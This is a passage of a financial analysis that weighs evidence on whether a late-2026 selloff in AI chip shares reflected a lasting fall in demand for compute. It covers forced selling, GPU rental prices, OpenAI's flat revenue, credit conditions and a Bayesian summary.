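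A delayed reaction to higher interest rates could explain part of the fall. Between January and October, the implied return on American shares rose half a percentage point less than Treasury yields. If it made up that difference all at once in the autumn, the invented firm would lose about 9% of its value. That is the most a delayed reaction can plausibly explain, and Nvidia lost almost half.

Fear of further losses explains even less. The VIX, an index of the movement in the S&P 500 that option prices imply for the next month, closed at 35.9 on 20 November. Martin's rule squares that figure to estimate the minimum return investors wanted above the interest rate, which gives 13% a year, compared with 4% when the index is at 20. But by 1 December the VIX was back in its normal range of 12 to 20, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Rally, Nvidia Rises as Markets Feel for a Bottom*. Requiring nine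 extra points of yearly return for one month lowers a share's value by less than 1%.

A higher premium on AI shares alone could explain more, but it would have to be very large. Nvidia fell 46% over the seven weeks to 20 November. For the invented firm to lose that much, its discount rate would have to rise from 10% to nearly 14%. It would lose the same amount if its cash grew about 11% a year up to year 10 instead of 20%, which would halve the cash in that year. With the inputs used earlier, Damodaran's formula gives a break-even revenue of about $290 billion for a company worth $3 trillion. Nvidia's sales were running at $463 billion a year. Anyone who thought the price at the low was right therefore expected sales to drop by more than a third or margins to become much thinner.

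### Signs of forced selling

Forced selling was heavy. Wealthy investors in Hong Kong and Taiwan faced margin calls in early November, according to Hedgeweek's *Asia hedge funds hit by AI selloff*, and one Hong Kong fund, Aspex, had lost 16% in October. In the first week of November, hedge funds cut risk at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. Trend-following funds, which buy rising assets and sell falling ones, sold an estimated $57 billion of shares in the month to 23 November.

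The best evidence is the 4.6% fall in the price of gold on 20 November. Gold usually rises when yields fall and investors are frightened. David Meger of High Ridge Futures told 楚楚 that losses on shares had pushed some investors to sell gold for cash. An investor who had only changed their mind about AI would have had no reason to sell gold.

Forced selling probably made the fall steeper rather than starting it, because margin calls and trend-following sales both come after prices drop. In October hedge funds were mostly closing positions by choice. Their sales of shares they owned were 3.5 times their new bets against technology shares, which looks more like caution than a conviction that AI demand had collapsed. Across Asia in early November, managers who pick shares by studying companies led the selling, while computer-driven funds were buying shares to reduce their bets against them. The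 stock-picking managers could have been wrong about demand for computing, but they weren't selling mechanically.

Forced selling by hedge funds had probably also eased by the worst week. The Nasdaq Composite lost 10% in the week to 20 November. Hedge funds lost a little over 3%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. They had already cut their borrowing to a five-year low, so a 3% loss was less likely to trigger margin calls. The $57 billion from trend-followers is small compared with the $4 trillion that Nasdaq companies lost that week. To cause a quarter of that loss, each dollar of the trend-followers' sales over the whole month would have had to remove about $17 of market value.

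None of this shows that the sellers had short horizons. Goldman's traders noted that other large institutions were still heavily invested. This is weak evidence against explanation B. Patient holders would probably have sold too if they had concluded that the world would need much less compute, but pension funds and similar investors often take months to change their holdings.

### What the demand figures showed

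Nvidia reported quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, and expected about $130 billion in the current quarter, a rise of 12%. On 1 December its finance chief, Colette Kress, repeated that guidance and said she saw no sign of a peak in AI capital spending. Customers placed many of the orders behind these figures before October, so the figures are only weak evidence against a break in demand.

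South Korea's export figures have the same weakness. Exports reached a record $121.64 billion in November, more than double a year earlier, and chips accounted for much of the increase. Higher memory prices inflate that value, though not all memory prices are still rising. In November the spot price of one common type of working memory rose 1.7%, while the price of one storage chip fell 15%, its third monthly fall in a row.

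Hyperscalers kept their spending plans, Microsoft reported strong cloud growth, and SK Hynix easily beat profit forecasts. But the projections Ma reports, taken literally, show five companies' spending growing by about 25% next year, to $1 trillion, then staying flat for three years. If chips keep getting cheaper, a flat $1 trillion would still buy more compute every year, so compute use could grow as forecast while chip makers' sales stopped growing. The invented firm loses 43% of its value if fast growth ends after year 5. Chip shares could therefore fall sharply without any cut in the forecast of compute use, if investors who had hoped for more spending started to believe the spending forecast.

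Rental prices are the best evidence that demand held up. In November they rose 4.4% for the A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200 at companies other than the hyperscalers, according to EconoTimes. The A100 is two generations older than the B200 and its price still rose, so customers weren't merely moving to newer chips.

The unsold servers that The Information reported on 30 November suggest weaker demand, as does SpaceX's cut in its Blackwell rent. Brokers may notice a downturn before it shows in the indexes, since an average for the whole of November would hide a weak final week. But the American restriction on Chinese companies' remote use of chips, which took effect on 19 November, could have caused a brief surplus without any change in other customers' demand. SpaceX also seems to expect to need much more capacity. According to Kiplinger, it applied on 13 November to install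 about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells in Texas, although applying doesn't commit it to buying them.

The clearest sign of weakness was November's slowdown in spending on tokens. Spending grew 40% in October, a monthly rate that would multiply it 57-fold in a year, so growth had to slow. November's 8% would still multiply spending two and a half times in a year, but that would disappoint a forecaster who had expected, say, fivefold growth.

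OpenAI's revenue is more worrying because the company is so large. The Wall Street Journal's sources, as summarised in 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and roughly 20% below its internal outlook. That outlook was therefore around $62 billion, which would have meant growth of about 25% since September. In the third quarter, revenue had grown nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to 杨 (2026), *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*.

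The Journal's sources blamed a weak reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. That can only be part of the reason, because revenue had been flat since the end of September and OpenAI didn't release the model until mid-November. Individuals and businesses had increased their spending less than OpenAI expected, and they may have spent the money with a competitor. Anthropic leads in coding and office tools, and if it gained what OpenAI missed, total compute use could be on forecast. The two companies' combined revenue would settle this, but Anthropic hasn't yet reported for the fourth quarter. OpenAI responded that its advertising business, now at a yearly rate of $3 billion, is growing quickly.

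### Credit

Weak companies found it much harder to borrow, while strong ones could still do so easily. Neoclouds' borrowing costs rose sharply, and CoreWeave's shares briefly fell below $40 on 20 November, less than their March 2025 IPO price. In the last week of October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and SpaceX completed $40 billion of debt financing. Some of the strain wasn't specific to AI. Hedgeweek reported that by early November a sell-off in junk bonds (the debt of companies with low credit ratings) was hurting credit funds around the world.

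Microsoft is speeding up its spending, so this looks like a shortage of money rather than customers. Nvidia may make that shortage worse. Croucher reports that the company now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about backing its customers' data-centre loans, and a neocloud that loses both its lender and its guarantor can't buy chips even if tenants are waiting.

If tighter credit leads to a lasting fall in compute use, it will most likely do so through OpenAI's finances. OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, or close to $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. It had more than $130 billion of cash at the end of September. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was 109% of revenue, or about $11 billion. At that rate the cash would last about three years, but it would run out far sooner if spending rises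 as the commitments require. OpenAI has already reduced the size of its latest fundraising and its target valuation. If revenue stays flat and investors become less willing to fund it, OpenAI will have to renegotiate its commitments, and any forecast of compute use that counted the full $750 billion will be too high.

### How analysts read the fall

Most analysts who saw no lasting change, such as Wong, relied on the contrast between share prices and current business. Dan Ives called the selling a "perfect storm" of the election and the data-centre backlash, Huang's exit, and a Federal Reserve intent on raising rates, and said that selling was the wrong move. Of these causes, only the data-centre backlash directly concerns compute use, and it does so through supply. His list is therefore consistent with unchanged demand, but it leaves out AI revenue, the cause most relevant to demand. Mark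 Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, made another argument from past false alarms, comparing November with the tariff shock and the start of the Middle East conflict, when investors' worst fears didn't come true.

Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners came closest to explanation B. He said shares were repricing to reflect slower data-centre construction, fewer sources of funding and weak profit growth from AI. All of these could lower future compute use, but he also thinks slower spending would make the cycle last longer, which suggests delay more than permanent loss. Massimo Santicchia, head of US equities at the investment firm Procyon, said the fall was no longer only about high valuations and was spreading. Ten of the 11 sectors in the S&P 500 did fall on 20 November, but technology lost 7.1% while consumer staples rose 0.7%, so the selling did not look like a general loss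 of faith in the economy.

Other analysts avoided the question of demand. Christopher Larkin of the broker E*Trade noted that only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had become bear markets. This is a useful base rate for share prices, but a correction can end quickly even when forecasts of demand for computing have fallen permanently. Croucher thought the fall reflected investors' judgment of how companies finance AI, not of the technology, and the credit evidence supports this reading. He also observed that a structural correction and a passing panic look alike while they are happening.

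The likely reasons for the rebound had nothing to do with how much computing the world will want in 2031. It began on the day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and the Associated Press named his return as one of its big drivers. No company published figures that day on rents, usage or orders that could have changed a forecast of compute use. AMD and Broadcom also rose sharply, although Huang doesn't run them, so relief and the end of forced selling probably helped too. The rebound was also not proof that the panic had passed, though some people were tempted to think so. On 1 December Lango, who was "not calling bottom yet", argued that selling pressure was running out because bad headlines had stopped producing new lows. Three days later, Nvidia fell more than 7% on a bad headline about OpenAI.

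### What the findings add up to

| Finding | Bearing on the two explanations |
| --- | --- |
| Margin calls, gold sold for cash, trend-followers' sales | Favours a fall without any change in demand |
| Rents up in November for three generations of chips | Favours unchanged demand |
| Large institutions still heavily invested | Slightly favours unchanged demand |
| OpenAI's revenue flat for two months | Favours B, unless rivals gained the customers |
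| Slower growth in spending on tokens | Slightly favours B |
| Unsold servers and SpaceX's rent cut | Favours B, unless the China rule caused a brief surplus |
| Nvidia's record quarter and guidance, South Korean exports | Fits both |
| Hyperscalers' unchanged spending plans | Fits both so far |
| Neoclouds' higher borrowing costs | Fits both |
| The size of the fall, and the rebound | Fits both |

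Many of these findings share a cause, so they should be combined into only two pieces of evidence before applying Bayes' rule. The first is that rents and orders were mostly still rising, with a few reports of a surplus. The probability of seeing this might be 0.5 two months after a break and 0.8 without one. The second is that spending by AI's users had slowed, with OpenAI's flat revenue as the main evidence. The probability of seeing this might be 0.6 after a break and 0.3 without one. These probabilities are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

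If the chance of a break starts at 25%, the first clue lowers it to 17% and the second raises it to 29%, so two months of evidence have barely changed the estimate. A starting chance of 10% ends at 12%, and one of 50% ends at 56%. An analyst should have low confidence in any figure in that range, but can be fairly confident that nothing published by 4 December justifies certainty either way.

Explanation B is therefore less likely than not, but explanation A is also poorly supported, because there is little evidence that the sellers had short horizons. Forced selling and Nvidia's own troubles better explain the parts of the fall that reversed. On 1 December Nvidia was still about a third below its record. If a delayed reaction to higher rates explains 9 points of that, a fall of more than a quarter remains. Investors may have expected lower profits, because of thinner margins, competition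 or an end to spending growth in 2027, or the October price may have been too high. Either could be true even if compute use was exactly on forecast.

The most useful missing evidence is long-range forecasts of compute use made by the same people in September and again in December. Without them, the model developers' fourth-quarter revenue will probably matter most. If Anthropic and others gained what OpenAI missed, the second clue loses nearly all its force and the estimate returns to about 17%, which is also the threshold in the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to sign a data-centre lease. The firm should wait at 29% and sign at 12%. It should probably buy an option to delay until the revenue results appear in early 2027, if it can get one cheaply.
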